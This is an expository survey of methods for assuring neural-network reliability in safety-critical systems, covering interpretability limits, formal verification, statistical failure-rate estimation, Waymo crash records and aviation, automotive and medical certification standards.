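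Unstable features may not matter much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones often belong to small groups of dimensions that recur across runs, but each run divides those dimensions along different axes, much like the rotated encoders in the previous section. A safety argument should therefore rely on stable features and shouldn't treat any one list of features as a complete inventory of what the network represents.

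Comparisons with simple baselines are more damaging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders in which some parts kept their random starting values. A classifier predicting a property from five of their features did only 3 to 8% worse than one using features from fully trained autoencoders. Another version, whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, preserved the language model's outputs about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Good scores on these measures are therefore not evidence that trained features are meaningful, though they may be.

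### Unexplained error

An autoencoder's rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, and the network may use what the autoencoder leaves out. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines this problem in five language models with up to about two billion parameters. It tests sparse autoencoders as well as transcoders, which approximate part of a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations.

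The researchers first changed the wording of sentences while trying to preserve the meaning. In one example, the most active features described growing a pathogen culture before the paraphrase and workplace culture after it. An auditor who read only the features would have refused the original request and approved the paraphrase. When the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after averaged 0.37 across the layers of GPT-2's autoencoder, which corresponds to about 11 shared features. The overlap was higher for Gemma 2 2B, at 0.78.

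The researchers then used formal verification to bound the autoencoder's error for every point in a region around the activations that changes in wording produce. In the first layer of GPT-2, they proved that no reconstructed value was off by more than 1. The changes in wording altered the model's own activations by similar amounts, so an error that large would matter, and the bound was larger in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the bound in one layer by about 90%. Even so, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay in the top 20.

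Part of this instability comes from the language model, since GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet track the whole region of inputs through the model.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation is more useful for a reliability claim if it leads to a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive proofs from explanations of 151 small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights. Each transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest.

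The researchers first worked out how the transformers do this. Each gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention weight as a number that is smaller by 1. They then wrote programs that use parts of this explanation to calculate a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

| Proof | What it relies on | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
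|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | How the transformer's separate paths combine | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | The fuller explanation of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force because it needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Attention takes weighted averages, so if the transformer is right on certain simpler inputs made from the numbers in a sequence, it must also be right on the sequence itself. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation further by calculating the effects of different parts of the transformer separately and assuming the worst case for each. Some versions also replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one that depends only on the size of the attended number, and one of these proved an accuracy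 of 67.5%.

Proofs that assume the worst case can greatly overestimate error. When the researchers separately simplified each of the weight tables that produce the attention scores, every leftover error was small, but the proof had to cover the case where they all combined in the most harmful way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Interval arithmetic loses precision for much the same reason, and the problem is likely to be worse in networks with more layers.

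For this task, testing a random sample of 10,000 inputs would have shown, with high confidence and little effort, that the accuracy was close to 99.9%. The cubic proof gives certainty, but only that the accuracy is at least some lower figure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues found that the bounds were tighter for transformers whose attention scores fit the simplified table better.

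### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that is thought to produce some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually find one by removing components one at a time, leaving a component out if the output barely changes on some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this check with a proof. They join the whole network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the scores of the two can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a region around the chosen images. If the verifier cannot rule this out, they keep the component.

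The table shows the average results. The parts are neurons in the handwritten-digit task and filters in the other tasks. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies across the whole image.

| Task | Parts in the network | Sampled circuit: parts | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Certified circuit: parts | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
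| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits passed, by construction. The sampled circuits took less than a second each to find, but most failed to match the network somewhere within a small distance of the images used to find them. A second kind of guarantee, which lets the removed parts take any values they could have in that region instead of setting them to zero, took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

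The certified circuits are narrow explanations. Each digit circuit covers three images of one digit, with pixel changes of at most 0.01, and the network has only 10,479 parameters. The tolerance applies only to the score for the correct class, so the circuit and the network could still give different answers. Allowing larger pixel changes makes the circuits less informative. With changes of up to 0.05, the average certified digit circuit contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it was hardly simpler than the network.

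*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies verification at the scale of GPT-2 by changing the network to make it easier to verify. It removes operations that are hard to verify and replaces some attention heads, the units that move information between words, with short programs. A circuit with three connections then provably chose the right closing quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and the full set of checks took 67 seconds. The proof applies only to the modified network and those prompts. On a nearly identical task with brackets, the circuit gave exact results only when it included all 144 attention heads.

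### The dispute over partial explanations

A verifier can prove a property for infinitely many untested inputs without anyone understanding the network, and a random sample supports an estimate for other inputs from the same source. Supporters of this research therefore go too far when they argue that only an understanding of the mechanism can justify claims about untested inputs. Their argument is better for inputs that neither method reaches, such as unfamiliar weather or a trigger that no tester has thought of. The compact proofs are the best evidence for it, because knowledge of the mechanism let Gross and colleagues cover every possible input with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run them all. But their transformers had one layer and a task with an exact specification.

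Critics object that a partial explanation may leave out the part that causes a failure. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe. Several results above support this objection, including the sampled circuits that failed verification and the features that vanished when the wording changed. Careful work on small problems has also been incomplete. One group explained how networks learn a type of abstract algebra, a second argued that the explanation missed something and proposed a different one, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

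A network can also produce the same behaviour in more than one way. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with six parts, in which one part alone computes the right output and so does a pair of other parts. A reviewer who found either circuit could prove that it matched the whole network and still not know about the other. Somani saw this problem in practice when he installed programs in a small transformer and retrained it, and the transformer recovered its performance by routing information around them. Disabling a harmful mechanism is therefore weak evidence that the harmful behaviour has gone.

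The objection is much weaker when the aim is to find a fault. If patching shows that a skin cancer classifier changes its diagnosis in response to surgical ink, the developer has found a shortcut, even if they know little about the rest of the network. To show that there are no shortcuts, they would have to account for the whole network. Barez and colleagues recommend that reports state how much of the network the researchers examined and limit their conclusions to that part.

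It is less clear that inspecting internals finds faults better than other methods do. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which automated auditors with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour in altered situations no better than auditors with only transcripts. Internal findings can still help a developer choose the next test. For example, if patching suggests that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks, the developer can collect images of people crossing elsewhere and measure how many the detector misses.

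## Estimating failure rates from operation

Inspecting a network's internals can suggest where it will fail, but a carmaker also needs to know how often. The most direct way to find out is to run the component in the conditions it is intended for and count the failures. Even a count of zero limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be.

### What a record without failures supports

Suppose a component fails with probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. As in the example of the 20 hospitals, setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

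(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the pedestrian detector finds 1,000 pedestrians in a row, its miss rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. To support a bound of one in ten million with the same confidence, the detector would have to find about 30 million pedestrians in a row. A single miss among n pedestrians raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

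Aviation rules typically allow a system one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, during which their software could not change.

Cars have a less strict target, but it is still hard to reach. US traffic in 2013 caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to a widely cited RAND Corporation study, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. If deaths occur, the distance is much longer. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, before the difference was statistically significant.

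Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, recall an older argument about such targets. Some systems need "ultra-high reliability", a failure rate so low that no feasible amount of testing could establish it. A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves by itself. Suppose an engineer has no idea of the failure probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next m trials will also succeed is

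(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is about one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand and provide almost no evidence about the next billion.

Simulation can supply more miles. By 2020, the driverless taxi company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on public roads. But engineers can rely on simulated miles only as far as they trust the simulator, and they need real driving to establish that trust. A claim of ultra-high reliability therefore also needs another kind of evidence.

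### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with earlier evidence. They first describe their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the results. When testing produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify the probability it assigns to every possible failure rate. A mathematically convenient prior, such as one that treats all rates as equally likely, adds assumptions that the assessor may not hold.

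Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this to the RAND example. The claim is that a driverless car causes at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the human rate. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's rate is at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate. This confidence might come from simulations or from a simple, conventionally verified safety system that can stop the car.

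The worst prior consistent with this belief has only two possible rates. It puts the 90% exactly at ε, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, where the car is too dangerous but has the best chance of producing a clean record anyway. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn)).

This reaches 95% when the first term in the denominator is 19 times the second, so

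n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. With only 10% prior confidence, the same formula requires 476 million miles. At 50%, it requires about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. The required distance therefore depends heavily on the earlier evidence, and an assessor who cannot defend the 90% cannot justify using the shorter distance. Since the assessor stated no belief about rates below ε, the method also cannot support a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer than a human, however far it drives without a failure.

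Under the formula of Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the total distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor must also state the lowest rate they consider possible, which the paper sets at 10⁻¹⁵ because a tyre or engine can always fail. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% at this floor. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² reduces the distance to about 920 million miles, and few assessors could say which of the two floors is right.

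The method is practical for less demanding uses. If a farm robot is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and the assessor is 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000, fewer than 1,000 miles without failure are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the classical calculation.

### Clustered failures and incomplete logs

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true of images from a camera. If a detector's failures come in runs of about 100 consecutive images, n images without a failure support an upper bound of only about 300/n on the failure rate, because the rule of three bounds the rate of runs and each run contains about 100 failures.

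Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor express doubt that test outcomes are independent, and again take the worst case. In some of their scenarios, failure-free testing at first raises the justified confidence but eventually lowers it. A very long run without failures is consistent with a highly reliable system, but also with an unreliable one whose failures cluster and that has not yet met the conditions that cause them, as might be true of a car tested through a dry summer. Assessors who begin with too little confidence can therefore gain nothing from further failure-free testing, and in some cases a few isolated failures would leave them more confident than no failures would.

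Failure-rate estimates also depend on the quality of the records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) studied a monitor that either allows a driving plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a dangerous plan, but many logs don't record which kind of failure happened. The researchers calculated whether an assessor who works from such a log and assumes the worst case is still being cautious.

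Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it can matter a great deal. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total failure rate is very low, and the monitor then raises a false alarm. In the worst case consistent with this belief, a good monitor never raises false alarms, so this monitor must be a bad one, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred misses this possibility and concludes that a finite number of successes will be enough.

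The requirement becomes finite if the assessor can be certain that both kinds of failure have nonzero probability, but it remains much larger than when the analysis ignores the kind of failure. In one example, with a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind, a monitor that failed after about 900 billion correct decisions needed about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence. This was about a thousand times what the analysis that ignored the kind of failure required.

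These figures are illustrative. Nobody has calibrated them against real hazards, and they come from worst cases that a reasonable assessor might reject. Still, the remedy takes little effort. If the log doesn't show which failures were misses, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split and using the lowest. With two failures, that means calculating it for zero, one and two misses.

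Even with better logs, nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention. If the car brakes and no accident follows, engineers have to reconstruct the alternative from recorded data to decide whether braking was necessary. The study assumes that they decide correctly.

### Adding up failure rates across kinds of input

A failure rate applies only to a particular pattern of use. The operational profile describes this pattern by giving the probability with which each kind of input occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build the profile into their estimate. They divide all possible inputs into cells and calculate the overall failure probability as

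λ = f₁λ₁ + f₂λ₂ + … + fₘλₘ,

where fᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

Three large cells are enough to show the effect. Suppose a carmaker first sells its pedestrian detector in a sunny region and then in a foggy one:

| Conditions | Failure rate | Frequency, sunny region | Contribution | Frequency, foggy region | Contribution |
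|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 | 0.80 | 0.00008 |
| Clear night | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| Fog at night | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 1 | about 0.003 | 1 | about 0.012 |

The same detector fails almost four times as often in the second region as in the first. Fog at night makes up only 1% of use in the sunny region but causes two thirds of the failures there.

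The cells in the actual model are far smaller. In the image collections researchers have examined, images with different correct labels are always at least a certain distance apart. A cell smaller than this distance should contain only one correct answer, so one labelled image provides the label for the whole cell. The program then draws random points from the cell and counts how many the network gets wrong. A proof of local robustness could replace this sampling where one is available. The program estimates the frequencies by placing a small smooth bump on every recorded input and adding the bumps up, which requires no labels.

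Many cells contain no labelled data. For these, the program draws several points, lets the network classify them and treats the majority answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the model will rate the network as almost perfectly reliable there.

The researchers tested the model on artificial data, where each input is a point in a square, and on two collections of images.

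| Data | Error on held-out test | Average failure rate of cells | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the points in a square, weighting raised the estimate because the network made most of its mistakes near the middle, where inputs were also most common. The result is still less than a third of the held-out error. The model assumes that the data represent actual use. If they do, the held-out error is also a fair estimate of the failure probability, so the two should roughly agree. The network's votes in empty cells may explain some of the gap. The published upper bound is also doubtful. It is barely above the estimate of 0.49%, but the paper's formula gives about 0.88% with the variance listed in the same table.

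For images, the weighted estimates are higher than the held-out error because they also cover slightly altered copies of each picture. This makes them more realistic only if such alterations occur in use. The model treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, but real variation from lighting or dirt may not be uniform.

The number of cells is the main obstacle. Dividing each side of the square into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells, which a computer can check one by one. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and dividing the range of each pixel into two parts gives about 10²³⁶ cells. For the images, the researchers therefore used a second network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the frequencies in this smaller space, and checked only the most frequent cells. For the small photographs, they checked 23,000 cells at almost seven seconds per cell, which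 took about 43 hours. They gave no margin of error for these results.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method by checking a random sample of small regions and weighting the results by frequency. This does provide a margin of error, but it covers only the choice of regions, not errors in the frequencies or in the failure rates themselves. They applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and to a real ground robot that reads traffic signs.

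Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability for the underwater robot. For the ground robot, it lowered the detector's average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can make a system less reliable overall. They list open questions, including how to learn a profile for images from sparse data and how to label regions that contain no recorded images.

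### Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis now provide an operating record on a scale that did not exist when these methods first appeared. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller numbers in Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

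| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% fewer than expected, 7 instead of 93. Among injury crashes, rear-end collisions fell the least, 48% below the expected number. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

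The human figures come from police reports and cover passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them are not reported to the police. It does not correct the other two rows for unreported crashes, so their human rates are probably too low. But the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a careful driver in a modern car would be a stricter benchmark.

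The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, even if the benchmark is right. There is too little data on deaths for a useful comparison, because human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance at the 2013 national rate. The total distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there were no deaths, and Waymo's headline results combine deaths with serious injuries.

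Waymo selected and analysed these data itself, so outside checks are valuable. In July 2026 IIHS, the crash-testing body, published an independent study of about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's own analysis, though the two may count different kinds of crash. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception, whereas Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical, pointing out that crash data for driverless vehicles are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers.

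Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers on the streets where they operate. They are much weaker evidence about the neural networks in the cars, because a crash record covers the whole system, including several kinds of sensor, maps, conventional software and the company's choice of where to drive. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a separate sensor independently misses one in 1,000. The car then misses one in a million. Its record would look the same if the network missed one in a million and the car had no second sensor. A carmaker that copied the network but left out the other sensor could have a thousand times as many misses.

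Disengagements, the occasions when control passes from the software to a human test driver, are another common statistic but an even less informative one. Zhao and colleagues examined 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports and concluded that the trend can help in planning tests but doesn't show that a car is becoming safer. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. Judging companies by this statistic also rewards them for reducing disengagements instead of accidents.

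### Evidence after a software update

A record of 271 million miles covers more than one version of the software, and strictly speaking, trials of a network before retraining are not trials of the retrained one. Suppose a fleet has driven only 15 million miles since its last update, without a death. By the rule of three, these miles alone support only an upper bound of one death per 5 million miles, about 18 times the human rate. A fatal crash makes this problem worse, because the company will probably redesign the software in response, making its earlier data obsolete.

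One defence is that the overall failure rate stays steady as the networks evolve because a conventional safety system does not change. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation. A retrained network makes different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching the new ones.

Waymo's results are somewhat reassuring. In an earlier comparison, after 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists. The figures are now 93% and 86%, over almost five times the distance. The two results are not independent, because the later total includes the earlier miles. Still, a serious and lasting decline in safety after an update would probably have shown up, though a brief one might not have.

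Conservative Bayesian inference can also carry evidence from an old version, A, to a new one, B. The assessor states how confident they are that B is no worse than A, and the method finds the worst case that fits. In the earlier example, A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the human-level claim. B then needs these additional miles to support the same claim:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
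|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did from the start. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A was a hundred times safer than a human, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

Past a certain point, a longer record for A makes B harder to approve, because the worst case becomes one in which A was nearly perfect but B is dangerous. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

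These figures depend heavily on the comparison between versions. An assessor would need good grounds to be 99% sure that a retrained network is no worse than the previous version, especially since copies that differ only in their random seed can perform very differently on unfamiliar data. A developer could run both versions on the same recorded drives, but that would cover only situations the fleet has already met.

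Salako and Muhammad describe a more gradual approach by Bishop and others, called confidence bootstrapping. The company releases the new version to a few cars first and expands the fleet as clean miles accumulate, which keeps the risk at each stage in proportion to the evidence. This can work because, under the formula for future trials, a clean record of n miles gives only a 50% chance that the next n miles will be clean, but about a 91% chance for the next n/10.

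## How assurance cases and certification rules combine the evidence

An operating record covers a whole car and one version of its software, so a carmaker cannot base its safety claim on the record alone. It may also have proofs, test scores and experiments on its pedestrian detector, and it has to explain how all this evidence supports the claim. It can do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

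### An assurance case for the pedestrian detector

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for assurance cases for the UK's defence research laboratory. A case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence is enough. A claim such as "the car is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. Every split needs a side claim to justify why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

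The writer of an assurance case also records doubts, called defeaters. Some are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a report that the detector missed a pedestrian. Others weaken the evidence for a claim without showing that it is false, such as the fact that all the test images came from one summer.

Suppose the top claim is that the car fails to brake for at most one in 100,000 pedestrians who step into its path on a certain city's streets. The car also has a radar that can trigger braking by itself.

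| Claim | Kind of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every kind of pedestrian and weather on these streets | Hazard analysis and expert review | Nobody thought of some case |
| The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | Tests or operating record on a random sample of encounters | The streets, the season or the network may change |
| Invisible changes to an image do not hide a pedestrian | Formal proof or randomised smoothing | The guarantee covers tiny regions around chosen images |
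| The detector does not need a crosswalk in view | Transformed images, tests on shifted data, activation patching | It may rely on some other shortcut |
| The car slows down when the detector is likely to be wrong | Calibration and monitor tests | Some errors come with high confidence |
| The radar misses at most one in 100 of the people the detector misses | Radar tests and an argument that the sensors fail independently | Both may miss the same person |
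| The chip in the car gives the same outputs as the tested network | Comparison of outputs, ordinary software verification | Rounding may differ |

If a car's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its radar misses one in 100 of those, the two together miss one in 100,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 pedestrians detected without a miss support the detector's figure with 95% confidence. The radar's figure is much harder to establish because it concerns only pedestrians the detector has missed. Testing it would require 300 of them, and finding that many would take about 300,000 encounters, as many as testing the whole car directly.

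The company could instead test the radar on 300 ordinary pedestrians and argue that radar and cameras fail for different reasons. Nearly all the reduction in testing would then depend on this claim, which neither test has checked. A child half hidden behind a parked van, for example, may be hard for both sensors to detect. This argument is the weakest numerical step in the case. The claim that the requirements are complete is also weak, since testing against a list cannot show that the list is complete.

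The formal proof is the most certain evidence in the table, but it adds nothing to the calculation because it doesn't indicate how often the detector fails in traffic. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that proofs of local robustness can support low-level claims but cannot by themselves justify a claim about the whole system.

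### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation standards grade software by the worst effect its failure could have. The grades, called design assurance levels, are A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grades AI by its relation to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person and can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention.

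EASA calls its approach learning assurance. It replaces the missing link between requirements and code with checks on the process that produced the network. The main document is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain what it asks of developers:

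- **Data.** The developer defines quality requirements, such as completeness and correct labels, and checks the data against them. Separate training, validation and test sets must suit the conditions in which the aircraft will use the network.
- **Training.** It takes place before installation, mainly on labelled examples, and the developer records how each version came about. If the developer wants credit for the training process itself, the training tools also need qualification.
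- **Verification.** The developer measures performance on independent data, tests robustness and gives a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. They must also show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer did not degrade it.

The bound on generalisation is difficult to establish. A held-out test gives one easily, but it applies only to inputs from the same source as the test data. Theoretical bounds based on a network's size and training data are often so loose that they allow an error rate above 100%. EASA therefore funded a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods for bounding generalisation and for judging whether data are representative.

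EASA and Collins Aerospace studied in 2023 whether formal proofs could serve as evidence for learning assurance. Their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, used a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a bearing from sensor readings. The network's requirements concern stability and the direction of change, like those Collins contributed to VNN-COMP. A verifier can prove such properties but cannot show that the training data represent real bearings or that the engineers chose the right properties.

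EASA will initially accept only components below levels A and B. A network must meet every requirement of the level assigned to it, even if it is a small part of a larger system.

None of this was binding law by late 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet replied to the comments in September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released another concept paper for comment, covering Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

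### The joint standard and the American approach

Aircraft makers need rules that work in both the United States and Europe, so the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard since 2019, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It treats a network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, with its own requirements, data management, training and verification. Developers then follow the existing software and hardware standards, and test the installed unit to confirm that it still performs as the trained network did.

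According to slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised networks that stop learning before use, at level C or below. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. Guidance on use cases and reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

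The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no general rules for neural networks and agrees on the evidence with each applicant. It is starting with fixed networks in less critical functions and prefers to write standards after learning from real projects.

Research on level A has begun. For an FAA-sponsored report that does not represent FAA policy, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, invented a system that steers an aircraft to the middle of the runway after touchdown. Networks estimate its distance and angle from the centre line using three cameras. The safety argument has to establish three properties:

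- **Intent:** the written requirements describe what people need from the system.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is particularly hard to show for a network because the same weights produce its intended and unintended behaviour. In ordinary software, by contrast, a reviewer can point to code that matches no requirement and examine its effects.

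### Road vehicles and medical devices

Three standards for cars address most of the same issues. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses someone in reflective clothing. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and reduce the risk from both to an acceptable level.

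ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI. Developers following it derive requirements for the network and its data from the hazards to the vehicle, then assemble the evidence into an assurance argument. UL 4600 requires a safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle, with independent assessment and monitoring after release. It lists topics the case must address but does not require a specific number of test miles.

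US medical rules focus more on later changes. A maker normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the law changed in 2022, the maker can get advance approval for a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance requires the plan to describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

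For instance, the maker of a network that detects diabetic eye disease might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the new version only if it still finds at least 87% of cases on a reserved test set. The device must keep its intended use. The test is needed because evidence about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. If the maker retrained repeatedly until one version passed, it would be relying partly on luck, so the plan should limit reuse of the test set.

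The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease, also shows that regulators can measure reliability directly when the right answers are available. In 2018 Abràmoff and colleagues reported a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Judged against expert readings of more detailed images, the system found 87.2% of the cases that required referral and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. It missed about one case in eight, which matters less for a slowly developing disease with repeated screening than it would for emergency braking.

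| | Aviation (EASA and draft joint standard) | Road vehicles | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Documented and representative of operating conditions | Requirements derived from vehicle hazards | Representative of patients, with separate test data |
| Training | Before installation, mostly supervised | Developer justifies the method | Developer describes the method; can plan retraining |
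| Verification | Independent tests, robustness, checks after installation | Known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Performance tests, with clinical trials where the risk warrants them |
| Status in late 2026 | Guidance and drafts, with case-by-case approvals | Published, largely voluntary standards | In force |
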